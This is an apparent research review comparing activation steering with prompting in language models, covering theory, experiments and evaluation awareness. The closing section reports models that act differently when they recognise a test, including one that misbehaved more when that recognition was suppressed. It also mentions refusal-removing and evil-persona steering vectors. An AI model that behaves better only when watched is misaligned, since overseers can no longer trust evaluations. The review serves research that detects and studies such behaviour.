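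Some of the best evidence for steering comes from combining it with prompting. On Heyman and Vandeputte's format instructions, a trained constant vector at one layer achieved little by itself. When they added the same kind of vector to a prompt that contained the instruction, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 91.5% on Gemma-2-9B-it and from 61.8% to 77.6% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the other two models also improved. Coherence fell by 0.5 to 4.2 points. A plausible explanation is that the prompt specified the format and the vector made the model more likely to follow it.

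## The case that prompts and steering vectors make the same kind of change

Prompts, like steering vectors, work by changing a model's activations. If a developer adds "flatter the user" to a system prompt, information from those words enters the residual-stream vectors of later tokens and changes the answer. On this view, prompts and steering vectors differ only in the size and location of the change and in how precisely it fits the text. If so, steering outperforms prompting only when the prompt is too weak or badly written, and does worse only when the vector is too crude.

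### Measuring what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte measured a prompt's effect directly. They had a model write an answer with an instruction in its prompt, then ran the model over the same answer without the instruction. The prompt's effect at token i is

Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

The answer is identical in both runs, so the instruction accounts for the whole difference.

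If Δᵢ were the same at every token, prompting would be equivalent to steering with a constant vector. On Llama-3.2-3B, though, an instruction to be sycophantic changed activations a lot at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn flattering, but hardly at all at many other tokens. Suppose the instruction moves one token's activations by 2 units in some direction and the next token's by 0.2. A constant vector set to the average, 1.1, would move the first token's activations about half as far as the prompt does, and the second's more than five times as far.

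Prompts and steering vectors match more closely in the layers where they act. In eight of the nine combinations of model and trait that Heyman and Vandeputte examined, the usual steering layer was either the last layer where the prompt made a large contribution or the one right after it. Chen and colleagues had already picked most of these steering layers by testing where steering worked best, so the match is good evidence that the two methods act on the same part of the computation.

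Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitation method, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single direction v but learns a separate coefficient for each token:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

Here α is still the overall steering coefficient, and gradient descent finds v, w and c. The function λ computes the strength of the edit at each token from that token's activations, and it can be zero where the prompt would have changed little. Researchers call this a rank-1 edit because every change at a given layer lies along one line. One version of the training minimizes the difference between the edited activations and the prompted ones. Another only makes the prompted answer more likely, without requiring the activations to match.

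### How well the imitation works

The persona experiments show how much each improvement contributes. The scores below are averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, again at equal coherence. Every method except the difference of means was trained to match the activations produced by prompting.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
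| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Training a constant vector to imitate the prompt added 14 to 29 points, and fitting the strength to each token added another 9 to 25. Editing every layer then added over 20 more and closed the gap with prompting. These gains fit the explanation that steering had trailed prompting because its strength and placement were poorly chosen. Once every layer was edited, though, fitting the strength to each token made little difference, perhaps because later layers can redistribute the effect of a constant vector.

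PSR also scored higher than the prompts it imitates. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to PSR having learned only from the prompts' successes, which is a simpler explanation than steering adding something of its own.

On AXBENCH, PSR beat prompting when applied at every layer, and applying it at a single layer still gave large gains over earlier steering. Single-layer PSR trained to match activations scored 0.367 on Gemma-2-2B-it, about twice the difference-of-means score, and 0.900 on Gemma-2-9B-it, about three times the difference-of-means score. But a constant vector trained the same way scored 0.903 on the 9B model, so the gain there came from imitating the prompt, not from varying the strength by token.

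The imitation was less successful on IFEval's format instructions. The better version of PSR applied at every layer beat the prompt on Gemma-2-2B-it, by 68.7% to 66.8%, but lost narrowly on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, and by 71.9% to 85.7% on Gemma-2-9B-it. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the distance from the prompted activations. A single direction apparently can't reproduce what those instructions do, even with the right strength at every token. The method also imitates only one instruction at a time, while a real system prompt may contain dozens.

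### Why adding a vector is sometimes not enough

Adding the same vector to a set of points shifts them all equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested whether prompts do more than this. They gave models the same texts or images with two different questions, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?", and compared the activations at the last prompt token. Under the second question, images with similar numbers of people moved closer together, a change that adding a constant vector cannot produce.

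The researchers then looked for the simplest formula that would turn the first set of activations into the second. Across three language models, of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and three models that also accept images, a plain shift explained more of the change than any later refinement. When they applied that shift inside the model, it already moved the answers substantially toward those for the second question. But only an affine map,

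h′ = Mh + c

came close to reproducing the new grouping, and it also improved the answers. The matrix M can stretch some directions and mix others, so inputs with different activations get different changes. A steering vector corresponds to c alone. This supports the third view for simple shifts in behavior, and it also explains why a constant vector should do badly when the instruction asks the model to sort its inputs in a new way.

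There is a mathematical version of the same point. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered a transformer block, in which an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens and a small network then processes the result. Let a be the attention output at some token without a given piece of context, d the change which that context makes to it, and W the network's first weight matrix. Deleting the context and changing the weights by

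ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (a·a)

has exactly the same effect on the network, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + d). In real transformers, which have a residual stream, the equivalence needs an extra added vector, which resembles a steering vector. Both parts depend on the token. And since someone has to run the prompt to find d, the theorem doesn't show that a fixed vector could replace it.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) examines when a fixed vector can replace a prompt. An attention head computes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Steering one of those tokens changes both its weight in the average and the information it contributes, so it can stand in for an extra prompt token. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some vector gives the head exactly the output that the extra token would produce. The proof covers one layer and holds the other activations fixed.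 The same vector keeps working for some range of later tokens, and outside that range the error grows with distance. Longer prompts tend to narrow the range, and in tests on OLMo 3 7B they generally led to larger errors. A one-word instruction should therefore be much easier to replace with a vector than a page of instructions.

Zhu and Zhu's experiments also suggest that some of the damage from steering comes from applying it at too many tokens. A prompt acts from the start of the answer, whereas most steering methods intervene at every new token. The researchers edited only the last prompt token, or five consecutive tokens starting there. On Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the effect of steering at every token while preserving more accuracy on knowledge and mathematics questions. The brief edit also influenced how models formatted a final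 answer after long reasoning.

### Steering as a prior, examples as evidence

The comparisons so far used instructions as prompts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with few-shot prompting and gives a formula that predicts the effect of using both at once.

They treat the model's behavior as Bayesian inference about whether some concept applies, such as a psychopathic persona. In Bayesian inference, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. Each example of the persona in the prompt counts as evidence. A steering vector adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change in the prior. With α as the steering coefficient and N as the number of examples,

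log-odds = b + aα + γN^(1−δ)

The constant b is the model's starting log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the weight of the examples. The exponent δ allows the fiftieth example to count for less than the first. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

In an invented case, the log-odds of the model giving the persona's answer start at −4, a probability of 1.8%. Each example adds 0.5, with no diminishing returns, so eight examples bring the log-odds to 0, or even odds. If steering adds 2, the same as four examples, the log-odds start at −2, a probability of 12%, and only four more examples are needed to reach even odds.

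A steering vector replaces more examples when examples have diminishing returns. If δ is 0.5 and eight examples still add 4 in total, γ is about 1.41. After a steering shift of +2, the model needs only two examples to reach even odds, because 1.41 × √2 ≈ 2. The vector replaces the other six, which each add little.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. Each question asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and the researchers recorded the probability of the yes or no that fit the persona. They combined up to 128 examples with a range of steering coefficients, fitted the four constants to the results for some coefficients, and predicted the results for the others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual results. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take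 to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97. Overall, it fit about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B.

This success is partly due to the test being easy, since a yes-or-no probability that rises from near 0 to near 1 will usually follow an S-shaped curve, and many of the held-out coefficients lie between ones used for fitting. The more informative result is that steering shifted the log-odds by roughly the same amount whether the prompt contained few examples or many. The two effects should add in this way if both methods act on the same underlying quantity.

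The formula works only for moderate steering. For the three personas known as the dark triad (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism), it held for coefficients between −3 and 3. Far outside that range, answers drifted toward 50% even when the prompt contained many examples. On another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect in some cases. A yes-or-no test also can't measure whether steering makes the model's prose worse.

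### What the view predicts, and what would count against it

According to the formula, any moderate steering shift toward a behavior has the same effect as some number of examples in the prompt. Steering's advantage over a short prompt should therefore disappear once someone writes a better prompt or adds enough examples. Steering's 60-point lead on hallucination in Bas and Novak's study fits this prediction, since better prompts apparently removed it. If the view is correct, steering's losses should also shrink as its edits become more like those a prompt makes, as happened with persona traits. Steering's 38-point deficit on public figures in the same study would be a harder test, since the missing facts differ from question to question.

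If steering still had an advantage over optimized prompts and dozens of examples, that would count against the third view. Zhu and Zhu found a possible case. Prompting worked well when they wanted models to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, but steering worked better when they wanted plain text, perhaps because the models have a strong habit of boxing their answers. However, they compared steering with a written instruction, and under the third view, enough examples of plain answers would close the gap.

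The view suggests that an effective vector should resemble the change a prompt makes. It doesn't require identical activations, which would be too strict a test because *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steered states almost surely match no prompt. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found two cases where an effective vector didn't resemble the prompt's change.

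In one experiment, a Llama model received ten examples of English words with Spanish translations, but the translations were shuffled so that the examples no longer showed the task. Adding a vector averaged from correctly matched examples restored correct translation, but the vector was 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activations on matched and shuffled prompts at the same layer. In a similar test with verb tenses on a Qwen model, the vector was 77 times as large. When scaled down to the size of the typical difference, the vectors had almost no effect.

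Copying in the matched prompt's actual activation at the same layer and token also did almost nothing. Copying in its activations at that layer and every later one produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts for each model. So the matched prompt's effect seems to depend on changes at many layers, and a single early edit may need to be enormous to make up for the missing changes. This explanation would fit Heyman and Vandeputte's gains from editing every layer, and would leave the third view mostly intact. The researchers chose these tasks and layers because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical.

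Another result from Shih and colleagues is harder to explain by dose. They kept the task the same but changed which words stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect remained tied to the old words. The vector therefore worked at least partly by making particular words more likely, whereas the models could apply the examples in the prompt to whatever labels they were given.

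## Can steering produce internal states that no prompt can?

Turner and colleagues' thought experiment about eloquent mathematics suggests that editing a model's activations might produce behavior that no prompt can. Researchers can't try every prompt, so they have studied two narrower questions: which outputs prompts can produce, and whether steering creates internal states that prompts can't. It is fairly clear that steering almost always creates such states, but that alone doesn't show that prompts can't produce the same behavior.

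### Which outputs prompts can reach

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to drive a system, such as an aircraft, into a chosen state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to language models. Suppose a model has to continue a fixed text x, and a user can put any prompt u of up to k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that at least one of those prompts would produce:

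Rₖ(x) = {y : for some u of at most k tokens, the model continues u + x with y}

The model always picks its most likely next token, so each prompt has exactly one output.

The researchers took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, they searched for a prompt of at most 10 tokens that would make the model predict the token that came next in the original. They found such a prompt more than 97% of the time on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When the target was any of the 75 tokens the model already ranked as most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%, but some of the lowest-ranked tokens still became the model's top prediction after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

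These figures are minimums, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also concern a single token, and forcing one word is probably much easier than sustaining a trait through a whole answer.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit that covers every prompt, though only for one attention layer. Since attention averages over the fixed text as well as the prompt, the fixed text pulls on the layer's output whatever the prompt contains. Take the layer's output without any prompt, and let d be the length of the part at right angles to the desired output. No prompt of k tokens can reach the desired output if

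d > kγ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the prompt's vectors. If d is 3 and γ is 0.5, prompts of up to five tokens are certain to fail, while a prompt of six might succeed. The bound restricts only the length of the prompt's vectors, so it applies to soft prompts as well as real words.

### The limits of prefixes, and the replies

Prefix-tuning is a stronger version of the soft prompt that places trained vectors before the text at every layer, not only at the input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, note that a soft prompt can imitate any written prompt and a prefix can imitate any soft prompt, but the reverse is not true in either case. Any limit on what a prefix can do therefore also applies to written prompts.

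They found such a limit within a single attention layer. Let tᵢ be the layer's output at token i without a prefix, and suppose that a one-token prefix s takes a share aᵢ of that token's attention. The new output is

tᵢ′ = aᵢWs + (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ

where W is a fixed matrix of the model's weights. The prefix pushes every output toward the same vector, Ws, and only the strength of the push varies. It also can't change how a token divides its remaining attention. If a token gave 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, and the prefix takes half, the words get 30% and 20%, which is still a ratio of 3 to 2. Within one layer, a one-token prefix therefore works much like the rank-1 edit in Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitation method.

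The limit matters when a task requires a new pattern of attention. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix achieved 0%. But when they trained a model on four tasks that included both orders, a prefix could make it sort in descending order with 90% accuracy. Prefixes seem to work well for choosing among skills a model already has, but poorly for adding new ones.

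The limit is looser in deeper models because later layers receive outputs that the prefix has already changed, so they can attend to different words. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in its experiments but still performed badly, so fixed attention patterns may not be the main reason they fail.

Other theorems seem to contradict any such limit. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for soft prompts in a one-layer attention network with random weights. Some of these soft prompts may have to be very long or use very large vectors. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that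 there is a transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such results are compatible with limits on ordinary prompting. Some of the results allow trained vectors in place of words, and others use a specially built transformer. Someone typing a prompt into an existing chat model has neither advantage.

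Counting shows that written prompts cannot produce every output. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens and prompts can have up to three tokens. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 prompts, and each has one output. But there are 2⁵ = 32 possible five-token answers, so no prompt produces at least 18 of them. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for any transformer.

The limit on the number of distinct prompts doesn't apply to vectors, because there are infinitely many of them. Petrov and colleagues tried each of Llama-7B's 32,000 tokens as a prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. They then varied a single soft token, which can be any embedding vector, and found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without reaching a limit.

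This limits which exact strings of tokens prompts can make a model write. But a developer who wants a wistful answer would accept any of a huge number of wordings, and a prompt needs to produce only one of them.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt's average effect on the model's predictions shrinks toward zero if the answer grows much faster than the prompt. The effect of a steering vector applied at every token would not shrink in this way. But the proof compares predictions for the same answer text with and without the prompt, and that text often sustains the behavior by itself. A model that has already written three pages in French will probably continue in French without the instruction.

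### Why a steered state almost never matches a prompt

A prompt-reachable state is an activation that some sequence of real tokens would produce in the unedited model. With the two-token vocabulary, there are at most 14 such states at any layer, one for the last token of each prompt. Earlier tokens in a prompt add no new states, because an activation depends only on its own token and those before it, so it is also the final state of a shorter prompt. Real models have far more possible prompts, but still finitely many, while the space of possible activations is continuous. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can.

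A toy model whose activation is one number illustrates the proof. Token a contributes 1, token b contributes 5, and half the previous token's activation carries over. The prompt "a" gives 1, "aa" gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and "ab" gives 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. The 14 possible prompts of one to three tokens all give different values, ranging from 1 to 8.75.

We can steer the prompt "a" by adding a random number between 0 and 1. The result matches a prompt only if the number is exactly 0.5, which gives the value of "aa", or exactly 0.75, which gives the value of "aaa". These two points have zero length, so the probability of a match is zero.

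The proof for real transformers builds on a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The theorem shows that transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that if a model's initial weights are random, different prompts give different activations with probability 1. This remains true after a finite amount of training. In the toy model, "aa" and "b" would share a state only if b's contribution were exactly 1.5 times a's.

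The proof relies on a property of real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, its zeros take up no volume. The function x² + y² − 1, for example, is zero only on the outline of a circle, which has no area. The function max(0, x) is zero on half the number line, so it isn't real-analytic. The theorem therefore assumes that the model's activation functions are real-analytic, as GELU and tanh are.

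To apply this to steering, let r be the activation to which steering adds v, r′ the state that some prompt produces, and Θ all the model's weights. The squared distance between the steered state and the prompt's state is

g(Θ) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

A match means that g is zero. Since g is real-analytic, if it is nonzero for at least one setting of the weights, then the weights that produce a match have zero volume, and random initial weights will almost surely not produce one. This also rules out a match in any pair of prompts, almost surely, because there are finitely many pairs and their zero probabilities add up to zero.

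The simplest theorem treats v as random, like the number added to "a" above. A difference of means isn't random, because the model's own activations determine it. In the toy model, steering with a difference of means can therefore produce exactly the same state as a prompt. Suppose the examples with the behavior are "ab" and "bb" and those without it are "aa" and "ba". The means are 6.5 and 2.5, so v is 4, and steering "a" gives 5, the value of "b". This happens because the two sets of examples differ only in their last token, so adding v has the same effect as changing the last token from a to b.

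The theorem for differences of means rules out such cases by assuming that the examples vary in length and that the examples in each set don't all share a token at any position. If the first set is instead "a" and "bb" and the second is "b" and "aa", the means are 4.25 and 3.25, so v is 1. Steering "a" then gives 2, which no prompt produces. The steered state would match "aa" only if b's contribution were exactly three times a's.

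The assumption about shared tokens is doubtful for chat models, because their prompts normally begin and end with the same formatting markers. The published proof doesn't quite cover this case, but its conclusion probably still holds, since the proof requires only one setting of the weights without a match and there are many to choose from.

The last theorem covers the case where v is deliberately chosen to match a prompt's state. In the toy model, adding 0.5 to the state for "a" gives 1.5, the value of "aa". If the next token is b, both runs compute 5 + 0.75 = 5.75, but steering then adds another 0.5 and gives 6.25, which no prompt produces. The theorem shows that in a real model, too, such a match almost surely fails at the next token.

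### Searching for a matching prompt

The researchers also tested the chat versions of three small models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They used one vector that removed refusal and one that added an evil persona, with ten prompts for each. To look for prompts that matched the steered activations, they used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and repeats this at each later position.

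SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A first token has no earlier text to affect it, so it can have only as many states as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and nobody would expect one of them to match a steered state. SipIt also considers only prompts of the same length as the original.

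When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they usually got the original prompt back, even with high steering coefficients. So the steered states were closer to the original prompt's states than to those of the other tokens SipIt tried, even though that prompt without steering produced ordinary answers, very different from the steered ones. Distance between activations is evidently a poor guide to similarity of behavior.

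A second experiment used longer prompts, with between 1 and 64 examples of the steered model's answers before a new question. The researchers then measured how far the unsteered model's activations were from the steered model's on the same text. On the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the unsteered model behaved increasingly like the steered one with 32 or 64 examples. On the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance rose only slightly.

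This could mean that examples and steering work by different mechanisms, as the researchers conclude. But total distance also includes changes unrelated to the behavior. Suppose an activation starts 3 units from the steered state along the steering direction. Examples might reduce that gap to 1 while their subject matter and format move the activation 4 units in a perpendicular direction. The total distance would rise to √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, even though the examples closed most of the gap along the steering direction. Repeating the test with unrelated examples, and separately measuring movement along the steering direction, would distinguish these explanations.

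The researchers tried several other prompts in preliminary tests. When they told the Llama model to copy a steered answer word for word, it did, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. Copying is a trivial way to produce an answer, but the result shows that the same text can come from different internal states. They also trained prefixes of 1 to 15 vectors, which failed to reproduce the steered answers. The theorem doesn't cover these prefixes because their vectors need not match real tokens. A prefix that works may therefore exist even though training didn't find one.

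### Why an unreachable state may not matter

Any edit to a model's activations will almost certainly produce a state that no prompt produces exactly. This is true even of adding a vector a billionth as long as a typical activation, which will almost certainly leave the model's answer unchanged. The theorem applies equally to this vector and to one that transforms the model's personality, so it can't be used to explain why the second one works.

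Different states often lead to the same output, so a prompt may produce the same behavior as steering even when no prompt can produce the same state. Suppose the toy model predicts b whenever its activation is above 3. Steering "a" by 2.3 gives an activation of 3.3, which no prompt produces. The prompt "ba" gives 3.5, and the model predicts b in both cases.

Real models have the same property. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that several parts of a transformer, including its normalization layers, can give the same output for different input vectors. A common kind of normalization rescales each vector to a standard length, so it turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector. If steering doubled the length of an activation just before the final normalization, the resulting state might be one that no prompt can produce, but the model's prediction would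 be essentially unchanged.

A more useful theorem would address how close a prompt can bring the model's internal state to a steered one. If every prompt's state were far from the steered one in directions that affect the answer, that would be some evidence that prompting can't reproduce the steered behavior. The researchers leave this question to future work, so a prompt might still come close enough to produce the same answers.

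The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, and rounding can make a steered state identical to one that a prompt produces. In the toy model, steering "a" by 1 gives 2, which no prompt produces exactly. But "aaa" gives 1.75, which also becomes 2 if the computer rounds to whole numbers.

At finite precision, prompts can outnumber the possible activations. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and at 16 bits each they allow at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different activations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2⁶⁶⁴⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens. Some of those prompts must therefore share an activation, so the model can't be strictly injective at that length. Prompts may still be unable to reach steered states, because their activations may all lie in a small part of the space. The researchers also tested a version of the Llama model with its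 numbers compressed to 4 bits and found no matches in it either.

None of this conflicts with Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which predicts how likely an answer is and makes no claim about exact activations.

Shih and colleagues found a vector that succeeds without recreating the state a model normally uses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow moves through a system with eight states and write down the state after each move. One system was equivalent to turning and flipping a square, and the other was the quaternion group. The order of moves matters in both. For example, a quarter turn of the square followed by a flip gives a different result from a flip followed by a quarter turn, so the model had to keep track of the state instead of just counting moves.

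Shih and colleagues found 16 directions in the activations that held the order-dependent part of the state. When they changed the activations along those directions but left the text alone, the model applied the next move to the altered state 91% of the time in the first system and 80% in the second, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When they also changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the model was using the altered state in its later computation and the edit hadn't just made one answer more likely.

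They then steered the model on the quaternion task with a vector averaged from the outputs of selected attention heads. The vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time on new examples, but its edit was 2.2 times as large as the first kind, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions. Later layers may have converted the edit into the usual form, or the model may store the state in a second place, which the experiment can't rule out.

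A prompt can easily produce the behavior in this case, because a different sequence of moves leads to the intended state. An unusual activation can therefore produce ordinary behavior. It may also produce behavior that prompts can't, so a safeguard that fails under steering may still hold against users who can only write prompts.

### How to test for an unreachable behavior

A test of behavior would compare answers instead of activations. Researchers would first choose a trait that judges can score and set minimum scores for the trait, coherence and accuracy. They would then find a steering vector that meets all three minimums on new questions, and try as hard as possible to find a prompt that does the same.

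The search would need to include prompts written by people and by other models, automatic optimization, and hundreds of examples taken from the steered answers. It would also need many practice questions, because Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's performance is guaranteed to carry over to new questions only if there are many practice questions relative to the prompt's length in tokens. Testing on new questions would exclude prompts that simply contain the answers. The automatic optimizer used in *Non-Surjective* tended to write such prompts.

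A failed search would still be hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Researchers could test their search on behaviors that they know a prompt can produce. One team would write secret prompts and share only the model's answers, and another would search for prompts that reproduce the behavior. If the search succeeded on 95 of 100 such behaviors but didn't come close to reproducing the steered one, that would be good evidence that no prompt can produce it. If the search succeeded on only 40, its failure on the steered behavior would be weak evidence.

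Soft prompts would help explain why written prompts fail to match a steering vector. If a soft prompt matched the vector and no written prompt did, the likely cause would be the restriction to real tokens. If both failed, the behavior might require changes at places in the model that no input can control precisely enough. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that some tasks require changing the weights because even the best prompt is not enough. Those tasks would be a sensible place to look for behaviors that steering can produce and prompts can't.

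Proof is feasible only on a very small model. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and prompts of up to six tokens, a computer could try all 1,111,110 possible prompts. If a steering vector gave the model a general behavior that none of those prompts produced, that would confirm the possibility Turner and colleagues raised, at least for that model and prompt length. For a large chat model, a proof would need something like Bhargava and colleagues' bound, extended from one attention layer to the whole network and from activations to the scores that judges give the model's answers.

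## Can steering change trained habits that survive instructions to stop?

An instruction to drop a habit can fail because the model doesn't believe it, because training taught the model to give something else more weight, or because the prompt was poor. A steering vector may help in the first two cases, where possibly no rewording would be enough, but the third calls for a better prompt.

The most studied case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers test models before release to predict how they will behave in use, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than after release. Testers can try to turn off that recognition with an instruction in the prompt or with a steering vector.

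### Why an instruction might fail

"This is not a test" is a claim, and testers can write it as easily as anyone else. Bayes' rule shows how it could backfire:

odds of a test after the claim = odds before × P(claim | test) / P(claim | real use)

Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts at even odds that it is being tested, and that the reassurance appears in 1% of tests and 0.1% of real conversations. Because the reassurance is 10 times as common in tests, reading it raises the odds of a test from even to 10 to 1. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a steering vector shifts the prior regardless of what the text implies. It adds no statement that the model could treat as evidence of a test.

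Refusal is the clearest example of training that competes with instructions. A chat model can understand an instruction to answer every request and still refuse a harmful one, because its developer trained it to put refusal first.

A poor prompt can look like either of these, as probably happened with hallucination in Bas and Novak's study. One failed instruction is therefore weak evidence that a habit resists instructions in general.

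### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* with a model organism, a model trained to have some property so that researchers can examine it under controlled conditions. Their model added type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data a program handles) to Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. It also treated any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a sign that it was being tested.

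The steering vector came from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Steering toward the real-user side reduced the type hints. None of the pairs mentions code, so the vector probably worked by changing how the model treated its situation rather than by acting on type hints directly.

Anthropic has used steering to audit its own models. According to Transformer's 2025 news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as fake or suspicious content grew stronger over the model's training, and they were active when researchers sent the model emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested far less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

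Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* concludes that the model's alignment remained at least comparable to that of earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, under every attempt at suppression. The suppressed features explained only a small part of the variation in whether the model mentioned a test, so the model may still have recognized many tests. The card also notes that the effect could occur without strategic deception, because recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

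Later models gave broadly similar results. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that suppression raised deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, though the effect was still modest. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than its predecessors, again with only modest effects on behavior so far. These audits estimate how much a model's behavior depends on recognizing a test, which is useful to a developer even if a good prompt could have produced the same estimate.

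A fall in stated awareness is also a doubtful measure of success, because a model can stop mentioning tests without getting worse at recognizing them. The UK AI Security Institute compared an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 in tests that Anthropic published. When the models could reason first, Opus mentioned being tested in 17.1% of scenarios, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet. But when the testers asked directly, Opus was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than Sonnet at telling tests from real use. A steering vector could also reduce how often a model mentions tests without reducing its ability to recognize them.

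Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in open-weight models. They used Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs to find a direction in each of six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. At its best layer in each model, the direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages fairly well. But it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

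They then steered four of the models, from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, on 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark. GPT-5.4 rated stated awareness on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering toward evaluation raised the average rating by as much as 1.5 points on Qwen3-8B, 0.7 on Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 on Olmo 3 32B. On Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many settings produced empty answers.

Steering toward deployment didn't consistently lower the score. This is weak evidence that it can't, because at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered answers already scored zero. The increases are also less impressive than they look, because a vector made from sentences about evaluators may make a model write about evaluation, just as a wedding vector makes it write about weddings, without changing what the model infers about its situation.

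### Prompts and vectors on the same habit

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative direct comparison in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional series of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol. The symbol's presence or absence can therefore serve as a proxy for whether the model has recognized a test, even when its reasoning doesn't mention one.

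The researchers told the model that it belonged to the X100 series and then tried three ways to stop it from using the symbol. One system prompt added "You are not currently being evaluated." Another said that an enterprise customer was using the model. In the third method, the researchers added a vector at six layers, which they made from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the symbol for some of the 14 question sets.

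| Questions | No intervention | "Not being evaluated" | "Deployed" | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 79.1 |
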